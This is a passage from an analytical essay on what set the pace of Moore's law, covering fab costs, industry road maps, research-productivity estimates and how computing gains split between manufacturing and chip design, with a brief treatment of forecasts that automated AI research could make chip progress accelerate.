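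By 1995 he was less confident that the industry could pay. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), a talk to lithography engineers, he said that a typical production machine had cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. The newer machine processed no more wafers per hour, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so the machine cost per unit of area had risen about 60-fold. Over the same period, lines had shrunk from 10 micrometres to 0.25, which fits 1,600 times as many transistors into the same area. The machine cost per transistor had therefore fallen about 25-fold, before allowing for the extra layers on newer chips.

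Moore worried that the industry's capital costs were rising much faster than its revenue. Its sales were about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986. On the trend of the time, they would reach 1 per cent by 2005, 10 per cent by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He expected growth to level off and concluded that the rate of technical progress would be "controlled from financial realities".

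Sales did level off as a share of world output, at about 0.5 per cent in 2005 and 0.6 per cent in 2024. Spencer and Seidel report in *International Technology Roadmaps* that sales had grown by more than 15 per cent a year for several decades. From 1995 to 2014 sales grew by only about 4.5 per cent a year. If revenue had controlled the pace directly, new nodes should have arrived more slowly in those years, but the interval between them shortened from three years to two.

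### Fewer companies, larger fabs

Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. In 1995 Moore expected work on the first $3 billion fab to begin by 1998. If costs had then followed Rock's law, a leading fab would have cost about $270 billion in 2024. That year TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, put the cost of three fabs in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The cost therefore doubled roughly every nine years, and the Arizona fabs use wafers with more than twice the area of those standard in 1998.

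The industry as a whole could afford the rising cost of fabs. A $3 billion fab would have cost about 2.4 per cent of world chip sales in 1998, and a $22 billion fab cost about 3.4 per cent in 2024. Individual companies found it much harder. Around 2002, about two dozen could manufacture at the 130 nm node, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have reached 3 nm and below. Investment clearly did set the pace for GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer that stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 and kept to older nodes, where it already had the equipment and customers.

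The effect was weaker at the leading edge because the remaining companies took over the customers of those that left. TSMC makes chips for hundreds of designers, so it can spread the cost of a fab over all their products. In 2024 it spent about $30 billion on plant and equipment, a third of its revenue, compared with about a fifth for Intel in the early 1990s.

Having few companies could also have weakened the pressure to keep up. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that thinks traditional antitrust analysis doesn't suit chip making, disagrees. Its *Geoffrey Manne on Semiconductor Competition and the Economics of Moore's Law* argues that expensive fabs force companies into repeated, high-stakes races, so they keep competing even when few are left. The years after 2014 fit this account fairly well. While Intel was stuck on its 10 nm process, TSMC took the lead by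 bringing its comparable 7 nm process into production in 2018.

### The road maps

Chip makers buy the new machines and materials for each node from other companies. Suppose a supplier spends $500 million developing a machine. If it sells 50, each has to recover $10 million of that cost. A chip maker that wanted the machine a year before everyone else and bought five would have to cover $100 million on each. It would also need customers willing to pay for chips a year earlier. A supplier would be left with unsold machines if it aimed for a date before its customers were ready, and would lose sales if it aimed too late. Suppliers and chip makers therefore had a reason to work to the same date, whatever it was.

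The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, began to publish such dates in 1992. Its first road map scheduled a new node every three years for 15 years, from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes how the participants agreed on performance targets, the technologies that might meet them and a common path for research. Experts from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined the Americans in producing an international version (ITRS, 2001).

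People who call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy mean this kind of planning, but companies had started to plan around the law earlier. Lécuyer, a historian of the industry, argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore used his law to push Intel's engineers, sell its chips and beat its rivals. Intel could follow the law only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up the road maps to fix the "direction and cadence" of innovation.

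This account explains why the pace was so regular, and why one company's faster computers would have made little difference. If the lens makers were working towards 1998, Intel gained little by finishing its design in 1997.

But companies ran ahead of the schedule. Intel was selling 45 nm processors in 2007, the year for which the first road map had planned 100 nm. Node names had begun to drift away from measured lengths by then, so the true lead was smaller than those figures suggest, but it was still more than one node. Later editions of the road map repeatedly had to catch up. Semiconductor Digest reports that the 2001 edition scheduled nodes up to two years earlier than the 1999 edition had, and transistor gate lengths almost six years earlier. A 25 nm gate, once due in about 2013, was now due in 2007.

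Moore attributed the pace to competition. Once companies recognised that a new generation came every three years, he wrote, they moved to two years "to get a bit ahead of the competition". Publishing the schedule in road maps made it a minimum, because no company wanted to be the one that missed it. Running ahead of the schedule cost money but evidently also brought customers, at least when the lead was about a year. The road maps therefore explain well why the pace did not slacken, but not why companies stopped at two years, when going faster again would have put one of them ahead.

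### When physics refuses

One objection is that a plan cannot make a process work. If it could, any industry could have had its own Moore's law by publishing a timetable. Chip makers' own forecasts often failed. The 10 GHz processors forecast in the road map never arrived. In 1975 Moore expected wafers to keep growing about as fast as chips, which a colleague later pointed out implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The largest in production that year were 12 inches. Intel had strong commercial reasons to deliver its 10 nm process on time, but it still took nearly five years.

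Defenders of the economic view can accept all of this, because they need only claim that physics allowed a range of speeds and that companies chose one within it. If so, the pace should stay regular while companies have slack and slow when they run out. The change from three years to two in the 1990s is good evidence of slack, since lithography had not suddenly become easy. Companies could also have run more experiments in parallel. Intel's delay at 10 nm suggests that the slack had gone by the mid-2010s, at least for Intel. The last edition of the international road map, published in 2016, was organized around products such as phones and small servers, which Semiconductor Digest called a departure from the path of Moore's law.

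Even with slack, a company would need a reason to prefer two years to one. Economists have tried to work out what that reason might be.

### What a faster pace costs

In *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry*, Aizcorbe and Kortum (2004) built what economists call a vintage model, in which the year a company buys its equipment fixes the quality of the chips that the equipment can make. Better equipment arrives every year. An old chip competes with newer ones that do more for the same money, so its price falls at the rate g at which technology improves. The company goes on making it until the price no longer covers the running cost c. It will buy the equipment in the first place only if the profits over the chip's life repay the purchase:

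q = ∫₀^τ e^(−rs) × (b × e^(−gs) − c) ds

Here q is the cost of enough equipment to make one chip a year, b is the price of the chip when it goes on sale, r is the return investors require, s is the chip's age and τ is the age at which the company stops making it.

If g, the yearly improvement in equipment, rises, a chip's price falls faster. Companies then have less time to earn back the cost of the equipment, so they have to start at a higher price. When Aizcorbe and Kortum raised g from 24 to 58 per cent in one calculation, the chip's life fell from 3.7 years to 2.1 and its starting price rose from $775 to $1,070. Companies also stopped investing for about seven months in this calculation, because buyers will not pay the higher price until the equipment has improved enough to make chips that are worth it.

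So a faster pace is expensive, which might have discouraged companies from speeding up, but the evidence for this is mixed. When transistor counts on Intel's processors began to grow faster after 1995, chips went off the market sooner and their prices fell more quickly, as the model predicts. However, starting prices fell slightly, although the model predicts a rise. Aizcorbe and Kortum suggest that equipment may have become cheaper to set up at the same time.

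Aizcorbe and Kortum also take the pace, g, as given and leave the cause of Moore's law to future work. Companies in their model decide when to invest and when to retire a chip, but they have no influence on g.

In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai (2013) also lets companies decide when to switch to new equipment. Switching is costly, so a company waits until the best equipment on the market is ahead of its own by a certain ratio. This explains why successive nodes shrank transistors by roughly the same factor. Intel switched 13 times between 1971 and 2008, usually to transistors about 0.7 times the previous size. A company that waits for that ratio switches every three years if equipment improves by 12 per cent a year (on a logarithmic scale), and every two years if it improves by 18 per cent.

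The chip maker's decision therefore sets the size of each step, but the long-run pace depends on how fast equipment makers innovate and how well chip designers turn extra transistors into performance. Pillai attributes the acceleration of the 1990s to the equipment makers and the slowdown after 2000 to the designers, who could no longer raise clock speeds. If this is right, people at companies such as Nikon, Canon and ASML mostly set the pace, and the computers they used mattered more than Intel's.

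### A logarithmic market

In the comments to *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggested a different possible reason, that "the market's sensitivity to computing power is logarithmic" and Intel spends only what it takes to achieve a certain multiple. He gave no evidence for it.

Suppose customers value an amount of computing S at a × ln S, where a is a constant. Every doubling is then worth a × ln 2, whether it takes them from one unit to two or from a million to two million. An improvement that adds a fixed number of transistors loses value as chips grow, but one that multiplies the number by a fixed factor keeps its value. This fits how buyers talk about computers, since they ask whether a new one is twice as fast.

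If customers value computing logarithmically, they spend the same amount on it whatever the price, because each halving of the price makes them buy exactly twice as much. Flamm estimated that demand for chips was more responsive than that, with a price elasticity of 1.5, and Aizcorbe and Kortum used 1.3. At those values, total spending rises by 41 or 23 per cent each time the price halves. Chip sales grew rapidly for decades. In the United States, chip making rose from 0.04 per cent of the economy in 1958 to 0.77 per cent in 1997, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). If demand were strictly logarithmic, sales could have grown that much only if many new customers joined the market, which also happened.

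The larger difficulty is time. A logarithmic market explains why companies aim for a doubling, but it doesn't explain why they take two years over it. Suppose that each doubling is worth V to a chip maker, and that finishing it in T years costs K/T, because rushing is expensive. The company's profit per year is

(V − K/T) / T

which is highest when T = 2K/V. If V is $20 billion and K is 20 (in billions of dollars times years), the company takes two years and spends $10 billion. Now suppose that better design tools halve K. The most profitable choice is to finish in one year, still spending $10 billion. So a company that maximised its profit would have used better tools to go faster. A constant two years requires K to stay in proportion to V, either because computers did little to reduce the real cost of a new node or because rising difficulty offset what they saved.

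The road maps may explain why a company would not try to go faster. If suppliers and customers are not ready until an agreed date, a company earns nothing by finishing early and does better to meet the date as cheaply as it can. Intel's habit of buying only as much computing as its schedule required fits this explanation. But Intel would also have had to believe that its rivals would keep to the date, and in the 1990s they did not.

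### The AI boom as a test

Demand for AI chips since late 2022 has provided something close to an experiment on whether investment sets the pace. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024 (2.5-fold growth a year). That is several times faster than Moore's law. If a lack of money had been holding back progress in manufacturing, new nodes should now be arriving sooner.

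Most of this growth comes from making more chips. Nvidia's B200, released about two years after the H100, performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second. It uses twice the area of silicon and a variant of the same 5 nm process, so performance per square millimetre rose by only about 25 per cent, or 12 per cent a year. If that rate is typical, the industry must be putting about 2.2 times as much silicon into AI chips each year as the year before, and better performance per square millimetre accounts for about an eighth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is rough, because it rests on one company's chips and Nvidia has since moved to a 3 nm process.

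TSMC makes most of these chips, and its nodes have not come faster.

| TSMC node | Start of volume production | Time since previous node |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Spring 2018 | – |
| 5 nm | Spring 2020 | 2 years |
| 3 nm | End of 2022 | 2 years 8 months |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | About 3 years |
| 1.4 nm | Planned for 2028 | 2 to 3 years |

TSMC also releases versions between these nodes, but they increase density much less. Its spending on plant and equipment rose from about $30 billion in 2024 to about $41 billion in 2025, but the interval between nodes still lengthened.

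Nvidia used to bring out a new generation of AI chips about every two years, but in 2024 it switched to a new product every year. Some of the yearly products add memory without a new processor design. Even so, Nvidia had enough money and a strong reason to hurry, and it roughly halved the time between its products without waiting for TSMC's new manufacturing nodes.

The difference may be due to who received the money. An H100 sells for about $30,000, or about $150 billion per acre of processor silicon, although the price also covers memory and packaging. At Horowitz's rough price of $16,000 for a 5 nm wafer, TSMC charges about $0.9 billion an acre, close to Moore's old figure. Nvidia earns far more from each new product, while TSMC earns more mainly by building more fabs. With every advanced wafer already sold and only two rivals, TSMC has less reason to rush the next node than Intel had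 in the 1990s. Its incentives could therefore explain its pace, but so could the difficulty of 2 nm transistors.

The test is also early, because TSMC started work on its 2 nm process in 2019, three years before the boom, and extra money could have shortened only the last stages. The 1.4 nm process will be the first that TSMC has developed mostly with the boom's money, and its planned date would not bring back a new node every two years or less.

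## The view that rising difficulty cancelled the gains

Chip makers did not finish each node sooner than the last, even though their design tools improved every year. One explanation is that each node was also harder to develop, by enough to use up what the tools had saved. On this view the feedback loop was real, perhaps strong, but the industry needed all of its benefit just to keep to the old pace. Jed described something like this inside Intel, where bigger chips used up the extra computing. Four economists have since measured rising difficulty across the industry, although they were asking a different question.

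### Eighteen times the research effort

Many theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can keep improving a technology by a constant percentage each year, so they predict that research productivity, here the growth rate per researcher, stays constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on chips, crops and medicines in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

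"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a constant growth rate for chips of 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, the logarithmic rate of something that doubles every two years. The paper acknowledges claims that Moore's law was slowing, but a slowdown would only have strengthened its finding that research productivity fell.

Counting the researchers was harder. The September 2017 version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* bases its count on the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, including Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments and Samsung. Conglomerates also do research unrelated to chips, so the paper counts only a share of their research spending, equal to the share of their American patents that were for semiconductors.

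They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. If a growing industry has to hire less able people, it presumably pays them less, so they count for less. Dividing by GDP per person instead gave similar results.

The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014, doubling every six weeks. On average, each of the 21 or so doublings in the period took about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

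### Why the first figure was 75-fold

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) had circulated a draft in January 2017 that put the rise at 78-fold, or "more than 75 times" in its abstract. It took its spending figures from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and left out fifteen large companies, among them AT&T, IBM, Toshiba, Hitachi and Philips, whose chip research was mixed in with their other work. Several of them were already doing chip research in 1971, when Intel was three years old, so leaving them out made the starting total too small and the rise too large.

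The economists used the patent data to add the missing companies. Intel's share of the 1971 total fell from 2.7 per cent in the draft to 0.4 per cent, so their estimate of that total must have grown several times. The table shows how much the answer depends on whose research they counted. Its last column is calculated from their figures.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Rise per year | Extra effort for each doubling |
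|---|---|---|---|
| Every company weighted by its chip patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 10% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 14% |
| All research by chip companies, less for conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 16% |
| January 2017 draft | 78-fold | 10.1% | 22% |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 31% |

The Intel row mostly records the company's growth from a start-up into a very large company. In the other rows, the estimates of the total rise differ by a factor of ten, but the extra effort per doubling ranges only from 10 to 22 per cent. The economists also allowed for researchers duplicating one another's work by assuming that doubling their number raises effective effort by only about 68 per cent. Under that assumption, research productivity still fell by 5.1 per cent a year.

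### What dividing by wages leaves out

Research money also buys computers, and calculations became cheaper nearly every year while engineers became more expensive. A budget that could hire a thousand graduates in 2014 would therefore have bought far more computing than one that could hire a thousand in 1971. The economists divided all the spending by wages, so they treated the two budgets as equal.

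They did this deliberately, because they wanted to know whether a constant number of people could sustain constant growth, and the theory they were testing treats cheaper equipment as one way people become more productive. Any help from cheaper computers therefore appears in their figures as higher research productivity. Research productivity still fell by 6.8 per cent a year, so if computers helped, the difficulty of improving chips rose faster than that figure suggests.

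The model with two exponents can only illustrate how much faster, because nobody has measured the feedback exponent α for the whole industry. In its formula for steady growth, g = (1−α)n/(β−α), human effort grows at n = 6.8 per cent a year and g is 35 per cent a year. If better computers did not help designers, α is zero and the difficulty exponent β is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. Bloom and his co-authors get the same figure and round it to 0.2.

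Now suppose α is 0.1, so that computers ten times as fast raise research effort by about a quarter. To fit the same history, β has to be about 0.27. People then add 6.1 per cent a year to research effort and better computers add 3.5, so effort rises 60-fold over the whole period instead of 18-fold. If the designers' computers had stopped improving and everything else had stayed the same, effort would have grown by only 6.1 per cent a year. Growth in transistor counts would have gradually fallen from 35 per cent a year to about 22, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to just over three.

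| Feedback exponent α | Difficulty exponent β that fits | Growth per year with designers' computers frozen | Doubling time with computers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 35% | 2 years |
| 0.012 (Yudkowsky's guess) | 0.20 | 33% | 2.1 years |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 22% | 3.1 years |
| 0.17 (from Jones and Tonetti's automation rate) | 0.33 | 17% | 4.1 years |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 6% | 12 years |

Every row gives the same record, an 18-fold rise in effort and a doubling every two years. At the bottom of the table the loop accounts for most of Moore's law, yet the doubling time never shrinks. So the absence of acceleration is very weak evidence on whether better computers helped chip designers.

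Cunningham and colleagues say that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, but they call acceleration self-sustaining only when progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour. Chip making needed nearly 7 per cent more of those inputs every year just to keep progress at a constant speed.

Of the cases Bloom and his co-authors studied, chips had the lowest β. They put it above 3 for the American economy as a whole and at 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on which research they counted. In their account, research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies expanded research so quickly, and demand for better chips was growing fast enough to justify the cost. Under their model, if research effort had grown half as fast, transistor counts would eventually have doubled every four years.

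### Objections to the measurement

The blog Nintil reworked the data in 2020, starting with the list of companies. Intel dominates the spending, while others on the list, such as Analog Devices and Broadcom, may never have made a chip that belongs on a graph of Moore's law. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel raised its research spending 6.7-fold and AMD only 2.4-fold, yet by 2020 AMD was selling the better desktop processors. Nintil suggested that perhaps some companies had become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find.

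The comparison with AMD is weaker than it looks, as Nintil partly concedes. AMD was catching up with a leader whose methods it could learn from, and it pays TSMC to make its chips, so its research budget excludes manufacturing research. Nintil therefore tried a cleaner test that left out the chip designers and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose job is to fit more transistors into less space. Their research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, whether Nintil adjusted the spending for wages or consumer prices. Nintil concluded that no plausible choice of companies would make research productivity constant.

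An eightfold rise in twenty years is about 10 per cent a year, which is faster than the economists' main estimate. Part of the rise must come from TSMC taking over work from companies that stopped making their own chips, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Intel was the whole problem. Intel's worst failure, the 10 nm process, also came almost entirely after the period the economists' data cover.

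Another objection is to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a post from an American economics think tank, uses a figure of 25 times as many researchers and notes that they are now doubling the density of a chip that is already 32 million times as dense. It argues that there is no reason to be surprised by this or to treat exponential growth as the default. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, likewise thinks we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing inputs.

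This is a fair complaint about language. On the main estimate, 18 times as many researchers were adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip in each two-year period, or about 165,000 times as many per researcher. But acceleration depends on percentage growth. Whether or not the decline in percentage growth per researcher is surprising, it was large enough to offset both the 18-fold rise in effort and whatever help the computers gave.

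Research productivity could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to physics. Bloom and his co-authors mention that established companies may have shifted their research towards protecting their market position, and that cuts in basic research may have left companies with less to build on. If either happened, β would partly measure how companies and governments behave, and it might change when their behaviour does. The economists do not try to separate these causes for chips. The growing number of process steps and mask layers is good evidence that at least some of the difficulty was physical.

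Nintil ends by asking why projects should get harder faster than engineers' tools improve, but leaves the question unanswered. Part of the answer is that the published figures already include the effect of better tools, and the net result could have gone either way. In chips it was modestly unfavorable, with a β of 0.27 against an α of 0.1 in the illustration. No general law requires β to be larger, though a technology with a larger α would soon have run into some other limit.

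### The same figures as a forecast of acceleration

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives a rough 65 per cent chance that progress in chip technology would accelerate by itself once AI systems did all the thinking work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. It gives this estimate even though the industry needed 18 times the effort to keep progressing at the same rate, which seems to make acceleration unlikely.

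Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled a little over four times and transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which is roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. Forethought gives the same ratio, about five, for computing per dollar. Better chips can run more AI researchers, though they do not create more human engineers. If chips twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, and doubling the researchers more than doubles the quality of the chips, each round adds more new researchers than the last and the doubling time shrinks. The ratio only has to exceed one for this to happen, and even the 78-fold rise in research effort in the January draft would give 3.5.

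In the two-exponent model, this moves the researchers' share of the effort from H to S, which raises α above β. Forethought's forecast is consistent with the view that rising difficulty kept growth steady, because both use the same small β. Forethought argues that α used to be even smaller than β, and that this shift would make it larger.

The details are in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they describe as a rough research note. They start from five and adjust it:

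- They assume that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the research input, with the rest going on things like equipment, which cuts the ratio to three.
- Better chips also let companies train more capable AI systems, as well as run more of them, which they think might double it to six.
- Easy improvements run out, so they reduce it to about four.
- Some experts think that chips are close to the limits of current technology. The note lowers the ratio again for this, without giving a number, and still expects it to be comfortably above one.

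This list omits one correction. The ratio of five is based on money and, as with wages, ignores the extra computing that the money bought. If α was already 0.1, the true β was 0.27, and the effort that grows with the chips would have an exponent of 0.7, with 0.6 from the AI researchers and 0.1 from the computers that designers already used. The ratio after the first step is then about 2.5 instead of three, so the margin is smaller but still there.

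The assumption that the share stays fixed at 60 per cent matters far more. On these figures, any fixed share above about a fifth keeps the ratio over one. But a fixed share means that doubling the thinking adds the same percentage to progress whether there is one AI engineer for every test wafer or a thousand. If AI systems cannot replace wafer runs with simulation, the value of extra thinking will fall as it becomes plentiful, as in the weak-link models, and α could drop back below β.

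*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises a similar concern about the equations. It notes that economists have tested them against growth of a few per cent a year, and that they may not hold for enormous amounts of research labour because some problems have to be solved in sequence. It adds that the figures of Bloom and his co-authors combine labour with capital, so the returns to labour alone are lower, which is the reason for the cut from five to three.

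Manufacturing time is the other difficulty. With a ratio of three, α at 0.6, β at 0.2 and a constant budget for experiments, each doubling takes 24 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes two years, the eighth would take about three and a half months, less than the 120 days that Rapidus gives as the usual time for a wafer to get through the fab. Forethought accounts for such delays, estimating that printing new chips takes many months, and expects AI to shorten them. It also estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold before reaching the limits of the current approach, and perhaps a millionfold before approaching the physical limits on ordinary computing. A hundredfold is fewer than seven doublings, so without a new kind of chip the acceleration would end at about the point where fab time began to limit it. Forethought's odds also leave out regulation,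 conflict and other human obstacles.

The historical ratio of five may also no longer hold. The economists' data end in 2014, just before density began to take more than three years to double. If research effort has kept growing at 6.8 per cent a year and density now doubles steadily every three years, the ratio has fallen to about 3.4 before any of the adjustments.

Forecasts that combine several feedback loops depend less on chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the feedback between research sectors to the feedback from higher output to research budgets, and ask whether the total overcomes diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This result depends on disputed estimates of returns in software.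 *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that researchers disagree so much because the empirical work has used flawed data and models.

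## Where the gains in computing came from

Bloom, Jones and colleagues counted all chip research together, whether it went into making transistors or into arranging them. Judging the feedback loop requires separating the two, because computers help far more with designing a chip than with etching it. Even perfect design tools could have added little to the pace if nearly all the gains in computing came from smaller transistors rather than better design.

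### How to split a gain

Engineers usually start by normalising, which means estimating how fast an old chip would run if a modern fab made it. They credit the estimated speedup to the manufacturing process and the rest of the improvement to "architecture", which covers the processor's organisation, its circuits, its software and anything else the estimate missed. SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, considers it unfair to compare the raw speeds of chips made with different processes.

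There is no unique way to split the gains between process and design, because the two depend on each other. For example, a hypothetical chip has one arithmetic unit because the old process has room for only one. A new process makes the gates twice as fast and has room for four units. Designers then work out how to keep all four busy.

| Speed | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, uses one unit | 1 | 2 |
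| New design, uses up to four units | 1 | 8 |

The new chip is eight times as fast as the old one. If we change the manufacturing process first, the process doubles the speed and the new design then quadruples it. If we change the design first, the speed stays the same because the chip has no room for more units, and the new process then makes it eight times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply become shares that add up, the process accounts for a third of the gain in the first order and all of it in the second. Averaging the two orders gives two-thirds, but this requires the speeds of all four combinations of old and new process and design. Companies rarely build a new design on an old process, so researchers have to estimate some of these speeds.

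### General-purpose processors

*The future of microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) puts the growth in processor performance at 1,000-fold over twenty years and attributes it to faster, more efficient transistors and to designs that used their growing numbers. According to Zhang, in one generation Dennard scaling made the clock 1.4 times as fast and better designs improved performance by another factor of 1.41, which together nearly doubled performance. Ten such generations give a roughly 1,000-fold gain, to which faster clocks and better designs contributed equally.

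The factor of 1.41 is the square root of two, which is the performance gain Pollack's rule predicts for a processor with twice the transistors. So the design half of the gains also depended on advances in chip manufacturing. If each new manufacturing process had brought faster transistors but no more of them, most of that half would have disappeared.

Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012), in *CPU DB*, checked this split with data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. They measured gate speed by the delay of an inverter, the simplest gate, when it drives four copies of itself. They assumed that an old processor built on a new process would speed up by the same factor as its gates. Main memory has sped up far less than gates, so they also quadrupled the old processor's on-chip memory for each doubling of its clock speed. By a rule of thumb, this keeps the share of time it spends waiting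 for memory constant. They ignored wire delays, which they admitted is slightly optimistic.

They found that process and architecture had contributed almost equally since the Intel 386 of 1985, and that architecture, including software, had improved performance about a hundredfold. Both contributed to faster clocks. Between the 386 and a Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller but the clock became 200 times faster, mainly because designers divided the work into shorter steps. With faster gates alone, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz.

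The architecture half is inflated partly because Danowitz and his co-authors divide by gate speed but not by the number of transistors, so they count the extra transistors as part of the design, like the first order in the invented example. At equal gate speed, performance in their data rose with the number of transistors to the power of 0.37, so a thousand times as many transistors went with about 13 times the performance. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the transistors, because later chips also drew on more years of ideas.

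The other source of gains is software. The score on one standard test program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because improved compilers could handle its main loop. Compilers also produced some published "single-core" scores by spreading the work over several cores.

Hennessy divides forty years of gains differently. Processors went from handling 8 bits at a time to 64, which he counts as a factor of about 4. Working on several instructions at once contributed a factor of 10 to 20, and going from one core to 32 contributed another 32. Together these three multiply to between 1,300 and 2,600. Clock speed rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a factor of about 1,300, so the split is again nearly even. But 32 cores are mostly 32 copies of one design, and crediting them to the fab instead would make the split very uneven.

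### Specialised chips

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff counted the extra transistors as the fab's contribution. They used data sheets for 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 graphics processors to model a chip's physical potential, meaning what it could do given its process, area, clock speed and power limit. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the gain in physical potential. The result, which they call the chip specialisation return, measures how much better the designers used what the fab provided. In the invented example, the physical potential rises eightfold and the return is 1.

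| Chips compared | What improved | Actual gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips | Calculations per second per mm² | 510 times | 1.7 |
| Graphics processors, 65 nm to 16 nm | Frames per second in games | 13–16 times | 1.0–1.6 |
| Video decoders | Pixels per second | Up to 64 times | Below 1 for the fastest |
| Neural networks on programmable chips | Operations per second | Up to 24 times | Up to 6, lower for the fastest |

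Better transistors, and more of them, account for nearly all the gains in every row but the last, where the field was young and researchers were still finding better algorithms. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expect the gains from better algorithms to level off too. They also found that the first graphics processors on a new node used its potential less fully than the last ones on the old node had used the old node's, and that later designs on the new node recovered the loss.

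Switching to specialised chips brought a large one-time gain. The best Bitcoin chips did about 600,000 times as many calculations per unit of area as an ordinary processor. Improvements between generations of specialised chips account for a factor of about 600, so the switch itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1,000.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

AI chips appear to show the opposite. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) showed Nvidia's best single chip going from about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100 a decade later. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, divided the gain into four factors. The last column is calculated from those factors.

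| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process, 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 10% |

Shorter numbers save so much energy because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of digits, as in long multiplication. Halving the digits cuts the energy to a quarter, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it to a sixteenth. Neural networks still work at the lower precision, but many scientific calculations need more.

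Instructions that do many operations save energy because the processor fetches one instruction for all of them. On the older technology that Dally uses for comparison, fetching an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition together take 1.5. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices uses 110 picojoules for its 128 operations, plus a single 30 for the fetch. The energy per operation therefore falls from about 16 picojoules to about 1.1.

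Sparsity is the most doubtful of the four gains. The chip skips two numbers in every four, and its peak speed includes the skipped operations. Users benefit only if they first train their network to have zeros in the right places.

In a later talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally extended the comparison to twelve years and a 5,000-fold gain. Number formats now account for a factor of 32 and the manufacturing process for a factor of 3, which he judged by performance per watt. Joining two dies in one package adds a factor of 2, which he called cheating a little. The node names, 28 nm and 4 nm, suggest about a sevenfold improvement in the process, but he said the wire spacing had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three.

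Dally's list omits power. The 2012 chip drew up to 235 watts and the H100 draws up to 700. If the manufacturing process raised performance per watt 2.5-fold and the chip also used three times the power, the two together give a factor of about 7.5, or 29 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Counting transistors gives a higher figure. The H100 has about 11 times as many as the 2012 chip, and they switch about 2.5 times as fast, so its physical potential is up to 28 times as great. This method, which is close to Fuchs and Wentzlaff's, attributes 48 per cent of the gain to the manufacturing process and the larger chip. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the power supply could keep all the transistors busy.

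| Study | Total gain | Gain credited to the process | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and Chien, processors over 20 years | 1,000 | About 30 | About half |
| Danowitz and colleagues, processors since 1985 | Several thousand | Nearly 100 | About half |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff, Bitcoin chips | 510 | 307 | 92% |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff, graphics processors in games | 13–16 | At least 8 | Over 80% |
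| Dally, AI chips over 10 years | 1,000 | 2.5 | 13% |
| Same AI chips, counting all transistors | 1,000 | Up to 28 | Up to 48% |

### Recent measurements of AI chips

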